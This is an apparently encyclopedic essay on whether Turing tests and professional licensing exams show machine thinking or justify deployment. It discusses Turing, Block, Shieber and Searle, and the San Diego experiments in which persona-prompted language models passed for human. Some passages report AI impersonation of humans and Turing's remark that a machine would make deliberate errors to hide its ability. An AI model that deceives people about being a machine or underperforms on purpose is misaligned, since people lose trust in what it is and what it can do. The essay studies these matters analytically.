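# Imitation tests and professional exams as evidence of machine thinking and as grounds for deployment

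## What are imitation tests and professional exams meant to show?

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is answering. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original version, called the imitation game, in 1950. Professional exams are much older. Licensing boards use them to help decide who may practise law or medicine, and universities use them to grade students. Since about 2023 researchers have also given such exams to AI systems, and language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of text) now pass both kinds of test. People disagree about what a pass is worth, partly because Turing meant his game as a substitute for a philosophical question, and examiners wrote their exams for human candidates who had also spent years in school.

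### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth, but that insisting she is the woman wouldn't help, since the man can say the same. The players answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire), so that their voices don't reveal their sex.

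Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman. If a machine takes the man's part, will the interrogator decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play?

Turing's wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the machine to pass for a woman, and some commentators read it that way. Later in the paper, though, Turing gives the other part to a man, and the philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper, cites a 1952 remark in which the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted to test whether a machine could impersonate a woman. On his account, the man-woman game provides a baseline, and the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as the human impostor does. The version most people now have in mind drops this baseline, and an interrogator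 questions one person and one machine and says which is which.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because answering it directly would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from ordinary usage, he argued, the answer would come from something like a Gallup poll, which he found absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". One could, at least in principle, run the game many times and count the results.

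Using text also let Turing set the body aside, since he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still bring up almost any subject. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness (his word for a hidden player) declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after 15 seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not remark on the error there, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. A wrong answer can therefore help a player in this game, which is not true of any professional exam.

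### The criterion and the forecast

Turing did not define thinking as success in the game, though writers often report that he did. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." Copeland points out that Turing offered only a "criterion". Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would lose the game, so success can't define thinking. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does manage to play well. That reply makes sense if success supports a claim of thinking while failure mostly leaves the matter open. Copeland compares this with breathing. Someone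 who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can also be alive without doing so.

In the 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected that by then educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

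People have since mistaken the numbers in Turing's forecast for a pass mark. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* explains, the percentage and the length of the conversation are adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. The criterion has no set percentage because it depends on how often human impostors succeed. If men in the man-woman game fooled interrogators 40 times in 100, a machine that fooled them 30 times in 100 would fulfil the forecast but fail the criterion. In 2014, people announced that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of its judges. That result could at best show that it had met the forecast, and according to the entry, the trial was too small to show even that.

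Turing seems to have thought that a test without limits would be far harder. IEEE Spectrum reports that in the 1952 broadcast he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two dates need not conflict, since five minutes with an average interrogator is a much easier test than open-ended questioning. Anyone who says that a system has "passed the Turing test" should therefore say which version it passed.

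Turing also observed that examiners already play the game, with one of the two witnesses left out, in the viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. Follow-up questions like these test understanding because the candidate could not have prepared for them. Written exams offer much less of this questioning, and the professions that rely on them also use other checks.

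### What an exam does for a human candidate

A licence is a government's permission to work in an occupation, and a person may not practise without one, however well qualified they are. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) lists the usual conditions as education, supervised experience, and one or more exams. It cites estimates that the United States licenses more than 1,100 occupations, which cover about 30% of its workers. Licensing is meant to protect the public by making sure that practitioners reach a minimum level of competence. CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, a guide for licensing boards, states that the exam is meant to identify people who can do the job safely, not to select the best of them.

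In medicine, passing an exam is one of several requirements for a licence. Baylor College of Medicine (2026) tells prospective students that its degree meets the educational requirement in every US state, and that state boards also ask for exam passes, a residency (supervised clinical training after the degree) and other things such as a background check. Most of these students take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which assesses whether they can apply the knowledge and principles behind safe patient care. According to *About Physician Licensure*, a page from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), students routinely take two of the exam's three parts before they graduate and usually take the last during residency. So by the time doctors have passed the whole exam, other doctors have typically been watching them treat patients for some time. The boards also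 consider an applicant's physical, mental and moral fitness.

Lawyers face a similar combination. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) develops the tests for admission to the bar and investigates applicants' character, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Its new NextGen bar exam lasts a day and a half. According to NCBE's *Resources for Legal Educators*, most jurisdictions will switch to it between July 2026 and July 2028.

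The bar exam gives boards only a day and a half to judge whether someone can be trusted with other people's legal problems. In The Bar Examiner's *The Role of Licensure Tests*, the measurement specialist Michael Kane explains why boards accept such a short test. Law schools observe students for years and can set projects that last for months, but their standards vary between schools and even within a school. The exam covers a narrower range of skills but applies one standard to everybody, so the schools and the exam each make up for a weakness in the other. The character check is cruder still. It screens out people who have, say, committed a felony or lied about something significant, and isn't meant to identify the especially virtuous.

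Examiners have tried assessing candidates by watching them at work. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years on a bedside evaluation of medical students with real patients. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, they agreed no more often than chance would produce. Boards also can't easily check exam results against later careers, because people who fail never get to practise and so can't be compared with those who pass. So licensing exams mostly test particular competencies that a profession considers critical, such as applying a legal principle to a set of facts. Examiners then infer that a candidate who has these competencies is ready to begin practising.

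Business schools also give exams, but passing them doesn't earn a licence. Khurana, Nohria and Penrice point out in *Management as a Profession* that management has neither a required degree nor a system of examination and licensing. An MBA (the standard graduate degree in business) has become almost obligatory in consulting and investment banking, but even there nobody has to pass a standard exam before starting work.

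A business-school exam therefore decides much less. Terwiesch (2023), in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, gave OpenAI's chatbot questions from the final exam of a course in operations management, the study of how to run processes such as production lines and queues. A Wharton student who takes that exam gets a grade in one course. The school also used to let students skip the course if they did well enough on a separate waiver exam. One professor writes the final in about 20 hours, and assistants spend another ten testing it and preparing solutions. For the USMLE, committees of several hundred volunteers create the material, and at least two committees review every question. An MBA exam may still be a good test of operations management, but passing one means something quite different from passing the medical licensing exam, even for a person.

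### Three inferences from a score

When an AI system does well on any of these tests, people tend to draw one of three conclusions:

- The system thinks, or has some degree of intelligence or understanding. This is the inference that Turing's game invites.
- The system is competent at the work of a profession. Terwiesch's paper moves in this direction when it treats an exam as a way to find out how far software can automate the skills of managers and consultants.
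- Someone may deploy the system, meaning put it to use where its mistakes affect real people.

None of these claims simply follows from another. Regulators approve machines that don't think, such as pacemakers. A bar applicant who knows the law can still fail the character check. Permission to deploy a system also depends on things an exam score doesn't measure, such as what the system will be used for, who will check its work and who is responsible if it causes harm.

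Test specialists use "validity" to mean how well evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. A written driving test gives good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park. Strictly, then, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation or use. Kane's article in The Bar Examiner treats a licensing decision as a chain of inferences, from the answers on the page to a level of skill, and from that skill to readiness for practice. The chain fails if any inference fails. Anyone who draws the same conclusion about a machine needs the same inferences to hold, and has to check whether any of them relied on the candidate being human.

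An argument from a test score can fail when the score doesn't reflect the construct, which is the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. Suppose a child who has just begun to learn English takes an arithmetic test made up of English word problems. The construct is arithmetic, but a low score may reflect the child's reading. High scores can also mislead, when something other than the intended ability produces the right answers.

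How much a result should move anyone's opinion is a question about the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

LR = P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false)

Suppose a student who knows the material answers a four-option question correctly 90% of the time, and a student who is guessing does so 25% of the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6 in favour of knowledge. A teacher who began with even odds should now put them at 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%. If the answer key leaked and students who know nothing also answered correctly 90% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1, and a correct answer would no longer be evidence of knowledge. Few people doubt that a thinking machine could do well on these tests, so arguments about machines are mostly about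 the denominator, which depends on how easily an unthinking or incompetent machine could do well.

Deployment decisions may also depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers new safeguards or limits on a system's use once the system reaches it. For example, a developer might decide in advance that a model able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help will go only to vetted customers. This is the opposite of a licensing exam's pass mark, which brings a candidate closer to permission. A high mark in chemistry may be a reason to hold back a model, even though it would help a student who wants to become a chemist.

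## Why would passing for human be evidence of thinking?

Turing called success in the imitation game a criterion for thinking, but he said little about why success would indicate thinking. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor asked how anyone could judge whether the game is a good replacement for the question "Can machines think?" if that question is too meaningless to discuss (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes the same point with square roots. One could instead ask "Can machines work out square roots to any number of decimal places?", which has a clear answer, but nobody would accept that replacement. People who accept the imitation game do so because they see some connection between holding a conversation and thinking. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of that connection.

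### From conversation to thought

The most common account is the behaviourist one, that to think is just to behave as a thinker does. Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, read the game this way in 1952. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block formulated the view carefully so that he could refute it. He defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. He speaks of a capacity because a person who is paralysed or prefers to seem stupid can still be intelligent, and a stupid machine might get through one conversation by luck.

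Shieber illustrates why people find behaviourism tempting by comparing fluency with illness. Suppose you have talked for an hour with a man called Pietro, in perfect Italian, and a friend tells you that he is only faking fluency to get a scholarship. That makes no sense, because speaking like that is what fluency is. But if the friend says that Peter is faking an illness to get out of school, she may well be right, since an illness has a hidden cause and Peter can put on the symptoms without it. Behaviourists think intelligence is like fluency, while their critics think it can be faked, as an illness can.

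Behaviourism has problems as an account of what Turing meant. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that the game measures how often the machine fools the interrogator, which depends on the interrogator as well as the machine. A behaviourist could have given the machine a series of tasks, with no deception and no human rival. In a 1948 report, Turing also wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, which fits poorly with the view that behaviour settles whether it is intelligent.

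Moor's own account was inductive. I believe that my neighbour thinks because this is part of my best theory of why she acts as she does, and that theory includes processes inside her head that I never see. Moor argued that we could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. He thought a pass would be good evidence, though later discoveries might overturn it. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a pass would be better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor answered that thinking would explain it at least as well. In terms of likelihood ratios, they disagreed about the denominator, the chance that a machine that doesn't think would pass anyway.

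Proudfoot doubts that Turing held this view either. In the 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, one may not "go behind the scenes" and criticise how the machine gets its answers. Turing agreed. He also said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and call it "unimaginative donkey-work". Turing doesn't seem to have wanted evidence about inner processes. But others can use the game as evidence whether or not he did, and they need something like Moor's account to say how much a pass should change their minds.

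Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985) argues that passing for human might be strong evidence of thinking because the imitation game is a quick probe, a small sample of behaviour that would be very hard to produce without a much wider competence. Dennett compared it with a test that calls a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain elaborate fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them on a random day almost certainly has a lot more going on. Conversation can test for wider competence in the same way. For example, if a sentence says that a committee refused a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, a reader has to know something about committees, parades and why officials turn people down to say who "they" are.

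The quick probe works only if nobody prepares for it. A city that knew the list could borrow a Rembrandt and hire an orchestra for the week, and still have terrible schools. The probe also depends on what interrogators may ask. In a 2024 article in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, Proudfoot says that Turing's game disallows trick questions about who a pronoun refers to, which would rule out some of the most revealing questions.

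Proudfoot herself thinks that, for Turing, intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. She cites his 1948 report, where he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and described an earlier imitation game, played with chess. A rather poor player faces an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules, as a computer would. The first player may find it quite hard to tell which one he is playing. Turing said he had done a version of this, and that playing such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

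Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if it applies to a thing partly because of how people respond to that thing under certain conditions. On one theory of colour, for example, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Proudfoot reads Turing as saying, similarly, that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The word "average" excludes experts on AI. Turing noticed that one man may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not, and specifying the observer and the setting keeps the answer from varying with the interrogator.

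Unlike behaviourism, this account explains why the game has an interrogator and a disguise. If appearing intelligent under the right conditions is enough for being intelligent, a pass isn't evidence of some further fact about the machine. Whether the machine will reason well about a problem next week is then a separate question, and the inductive account and the quick probe are more useful for answering it.

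### Machines that fail, and intelligence that isn't human

Turing accepted that a thinking machine might lose the game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he can't think. A machine might also lose for reasons unrelated to its ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked, "Are you a machine?"

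Robert French built a larger objection on this in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, and who decide that a thing can fly if observers with radar screens can't tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes and bats fail this test. French thought the imitation game tested intelligence in the same way. An interrogator could ask each witness to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a breakfast cereal. People give fairly similar ratings, based on associations they have picked up over a lifetime and mostly can't explain. French argued that a machine that hadn't lived a human life would get such questions wrong, however well it reasoned. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes later made the related complaint that a test for AI shouldn't concentrate on the intelligence of one species.

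The Stanford entry replies that the charge of chauvinism is beside the point, because Turing never claimed that only a machine that passes can be intelligent. This seems right, and French accepted that passing is sufficient for intelligence. His objection was the practical one that we will never learn anything about machines from the test if only something that has lived a human life can pass it.

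That practical complaint has held up less well than the seagull analogy. French assumed that a machine would need human experiences to acquire human associations. But language models learn from text by people who have had those experiences, and it would not be surprising if a model could rate cereal names much as a person does without having had them itself. If so, questions like French's no longer prevent machines from passing. They still measure likeness to people, though, and a machine may become more like people without gaining any ability to reason.

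In *Intelligence is not deception*, Markus Pantsar (2025) objects that a machine wins by impersonating a human, and that it is unclear why a talent for impersonation should count as intelligence. He grants that Turing probably didn't think so either, and that the impersonation was there to make an experiment possible. Pantsar proposes putting an AI system into an existing online community whose members talk regularly, without telling them that they are judges. The system passes if they haven't identified it as a machine after enough contact. He also wants developers to have built the system for some purpose other than passing. This requirement seems like a real improvement, because a result is more informative when the system wasn't prepared for the test. The secrecy is harder to defend, since people who suspect nothing are easier to fool.

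### Interrogators who are easy to fool

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a small program that could imitate a psychiatrist. According to Block, it looked for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, "father" outranked "everybody", so the program responded with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It swapped "me" and "you" to turn a remark into a question. It stored sentences containing "my" and brought them up again when it found nothing else to use, and it had stock replies for when everything else failed. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

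Block concludes that it would be silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. A more complicated program, just as mindless, might fool nearly any human judge. Hayes and Ford argued in 1995 that the game is a poor experiment on the machine because its outcome depends on the judge's competence. In 1964, Keith Gunderson had parodied the format with a toe-stepping game, in which an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell from the way someone steps on it whether a man or a woman is on the other side. A box that drops rocks might do as well as either of them. Nobody would credit the rocks with a human ability, and Gunderson thought that success at one game was equally weak evidence of thinking, which shows itself in many activities.

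Gunderson's game is in one respect a poor match for Turing's, because the interrogator can learn almost nothing through a foot, while in conversation they can bring up poetry, then chess, then their own last remark. ELIZA's success is also weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because Weizenbaum's secretary was not taking part in one. The Stanford entry points out that to pass Turing's test, a program has to survive questioning by people who know that one of the two witnesses is a machine, in a reasonably large number of games. Block concedes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

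Only experiments can show how often alert interrogators mistake a program for a human. If they often make this mistake with simple programs, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is large and a pass is weak evidence of thinking. But Block had an argument that would apply even if the judges never made a mistake.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is very large but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. Some of the strings read as conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block imagines a very large and clever team of programmers listing all of these and storing them in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

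When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues like this for an hour, and all its replies are sensible. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of any clever pun it prints.

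Block doesn't say that of every computer. He thinks that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve new problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not the parents'. Nor does he require a machine to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made good films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different. He objects specifically to how little the table does, and a table that came together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as stupid.

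If Block is right about the table, behaviourism is false, because two systems could give the same replies to everything even though only one of them is intelligent. The inductive account survives because it allows that a pass might mislead. On that account, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a pass is to mislead, so it matters whether anyone could build the table.

Consider only the interrogator's side of a short conversation, 50 words in all, and suppose that at each point 1,000 different words could come next. The number of possible conversations is

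1,000⁵⁰ = (10³)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom stored one complete reply, the table would need 10⁷⁰ times that many atoms, so it could not physically exist.

The figure of 1,000 options is high, since most words make nonsense in most places. Shieber uses an estimate of about five bits of information per English word, equivalent to 2⁵ = 32 equally likely options. Fifty words then give only about 10⁷⁵ conversations, which is fewer than the number of atoms. But four more words take the total past 10⁸⁰, and 100 words bring it back to about 10¹⁵⁰. The lower estimate therefore lengthens the conversations the table could hold by a few dozen words at most.

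Block knew about this problem, and estimated that an hour's conversation would involve 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those that physics forbids. He also suggested ways to make the machine smaller. One was to restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, though on the assumption above that still leaves about 10¹⁴⁶ conversations of 50 words. He also thought physics might allow infinitely divisible matter, in which case the tapes could fit in something the size of a human head.

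His most practical suggestion was to combine a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. That could be enough for a machine that only has to do as well as most people, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble.

### Shieber's answer

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that we can rule out the machine from the conversation alone if we accept a slightly weaker standard of proof and a very modest assumption about physics.

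A weaker standard is needed because no finite set of questions can establish what a hidden system would do in general. *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire) gives a short proof. Suppose an observer asks some questions, gets the right answers and declares that the system can answer all questions of that type. For any question the observer didn't ask, one can describe a second system that gets that question wrong but otherwise gives the same answers as the first. The observer would have approved the second system too. Examiners face the same problem, because a student may happen to have learnt the answers to exactly the questions that came up.

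Shieber's substitute is the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. In his example, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier can't check this directly, so she secretly picks one of the two, scrambles the drawing and asks which one it came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all of k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. The verifier can make this chance as small as she likes by adding rounds, but never zero.

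Shieber applies this to conversation in two stages because he has to show both that the machine has a general capacity and that it isn't a giant lookup table.

For the capacity, he compares questions with darts thrown at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the red region is very probably larger than half the board. Now let the board be all possible sequences of remarks, and let the red region be those to which the machine would respond sensibly. Say that a machine has a general capacity if the region covers at least half the board, and require it to do well in at least three-quarters of k test conversations. For a machine without the capacity, the probability of meeting that requirement is

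P(false pass) < e^(−k/16)

With 100 conversations the bound is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The thresholds are debatable, and perhaps a capacity ought to mean 80% of the board, but any gap between what counts as capable and what people actually manage is enough, although a smaller gap requires more conversations.

The next stage rules out the table because of the storage it would need. If the interrogator's side of a conversation carries n bits of information, it can go in about 2ⁿ ways, so a table that covers a fixed fraction of them needs storage that doubles with every extra bit. A machine with S bits of storage therefore can't cover conversations much longer than log₂ S bits. The interrogator only needs to know some upper limit on the machine's storage and keep talking for longer than the logarithm of that limit, without looking inside the machine.

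Shieber takes the storage capacity of the whole universe as the upper limit. He supposes that every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres could store one bit, since physics doesn't seem to allow storage at smaller scales. That gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so its capacity is at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670. At five bits a word, 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

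Shieber then cites tighter limits worked out by other physicists. The holographic principle, which bounds the information in a region by its surface area, gives about 10¹²⁰ bits, and Seth Lloyd's count of the quantum states in the universe, leaving out gravity, gives 10⁹⁰. Shieber notes that the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides, so it rules out Block's head-sized tapes. He adds that even an error of a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in his estimate would not change the length of the test very much, because the length grows only with the logarithm.

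| Assumed storage | Interrogator's text needed | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ bits (Lloyd) | about 300 bits | about 60 |
| 10¹²⁰ bits (holographic limit) | about 400 bits | about 80 |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits (Shieber's rounded estimate) | about 670 bits | about 140 |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits (if the estimate is far too low) | about 4,000 bits | about 800 |

I find the logic of this hard to fault as an answer to the full table.

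However, 100 or more conversations are a lot, and the calculation assumes that interrogators' remarks are a random sample of everything they could have said. Real interrogators mostly ask what other people would ask. Shieber replies that a judge who builds each question on earlier answers may do better than random sampling, but this applies only to good judges, not to those who make small talk.

Short tests are therefore weaker evidence of thinking. A single pass in a five-minute game does little to exclude Block's hybrid, a program with prepared answers for the likely questions and tricks for the rest. The hybrid is a more realistic concern in so short a game than a complete table of answers.

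A transcript is also weak evidence, because the reader can't know whether the questioner was free to ask anything. Shieber calls this the problem of the "cooked demo". He also gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, so the sensible conversation comes entirely from the judges.

### Must a compact program think?

Shieber shows, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine that keeps passing the test has a general capacity for sensible conversation and isn't relying on a table of memorised replies. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, one needs the further premise that anything with this capacity and no such table is intelligent. Shieber doesn't prove that premise, and he says some other argument against the test might still succeed.

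The best-known candidate is the Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other shapes and passes them back. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Unlike Block's argument, this one doesn't depend on a huge table, because the rule book can be as compact and ingenious as one likes.

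According to the systems reply to Searle, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man in the room is only one part of it, along with the rules, his notes and the stored information. The man himself needn't understand Chinese, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because a process in his head could understand Chinese even if he didn't know what the symbols meant.

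The disagreement is about whether manipulating symbols in the right way could ever amount to understanding. Searle was sure that it couldn't, and Shieber thinks this is an article of faith too vague to argue against. Searle's Chinese room shows that fluent answers and understanding are different concepts, but not that the first ever occurs without the second in practice. Our intuition about the man in the room comes from picturing someone following a few simple rules, and a rule book that could sustain any conversation would be far more complex.

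Turing had faced an earlier version of this argument. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, and instead of arguing about it we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but didn't think we had to solve it before answering his question.

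Judging a machine by its conversation is less like judging another person than Turing suggested. When a stranger talks sensibly, we already know that they have a brain like ours and grew up roughly as we did. We have no such background knowledge about a machine, so our judgment that it thinks has to depend much more on the conversation itself.

Block also suggested some compact machines that might not think. One computes the path of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot move accordingly. It would say whatever that person would say when doing philosophy, but Block thought it was arguably just calculating trajectories. Another works from a theory of the person's psychology. These examples are much less convincing than the table, because the machine goes through a description of every step the person goes through. Block admitted that his case for these examples was incomplete,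 and according to Shieber, he has since said his claim about the psychological simulation went too far.

Language models are among the compact programs. A very large one, with ten trillion adjustable numbers at 16 bits each, occupies about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 2⁴⁷. By Shieber's estimate, a lookup table of that size would run out after about ten words from the interrogator. A model that converses sensibly for several minutes, on subjects the interrogator freely chooses, therefore can't be looking up whole conversations. It may still have memorised many common questions and stock answers, and we can't tell from its size how much of a given performance came from those.

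So Block's table is not a plausible explanation of how a language model passes. Block thought the table lacked "richness" of information processing, perhaps something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and he wished he could say more about what it was. A compact model could have this richness, but a conversation can't establish that it does until someone says more precisely what to look for.

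## Do current AI systems pass for human, and why?

Language models have passed three-party Turing tests, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and tries to identify the person. They passed in text chats with members of the public, and they do much better when told what kind of person to play. How much evidence of thinking a pass provides depends on what the successful models did and what the interrogators were looking for.

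### The San Diego experiments

The main evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a study from the University of California, San Diego. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They released their first results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full study in May 2026.

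Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed wouldn't reveal it. At the end the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The conversations had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

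The machine was one of three language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta) or ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the plainer prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, some recent news, and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character because it had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

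The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

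With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against online participants and 74 of 107 against students. Pooling the two groups gives

(111 + 74) / (147 + 107) = 185 / 254 ≈ 73%

GPT-4.5 won 185 of the 254 games. If the interrogators had guessed at random, it would have won about 127, with a standard deviation of 8, so its result was over seven standard deviations above chance. So the interrogators could in a sense tell the two witnesses apart, but they usually took the machine for the person.

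### Why a pass needs a control

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a human, each should be judged human half the time. But the same would happen if the interrogators weren't trying and chose at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. If interrogators couldn't tell the human from ELIZA, it would mean very little that they couldn't tell the human from GPT-4.5. They correctly identified the human in 77% of the ELIZA games.

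ELIZA still won 23% of its games, which is a lot for such a simple program. If attentive interrogators always caught it and the others guessed at random, ELIZA would have won half of the random guesses, so 46% of its games would have been decided by guessing. Random guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, however, because it pulls every witness towards 50%. If 46% of GPT-4.5's games were also decided by guessing, they would supply 23 of its 73 percentage points. The other 50 points would have to come from the remaining 54% of games, so attentive interrogators would have picked the machine as the human more than nine times in ten.

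The real share of careless interrogators was probably smaller, since many of those who picked ELIZA gave a reason. One picked it because "they were sarcastic", and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA sometimes won in San Diego because it was so unlike the helpful chatbots that people had got used to. This is different from the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities, which has long worried critics of the Turing test. In the 1960s, ELIZA impressed people because it seemed to understand them.

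Without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA. Unlike ELIZA, GPT-4.5 can explain a proof or translate a contract, so the win rate can't measure intelligence alone.

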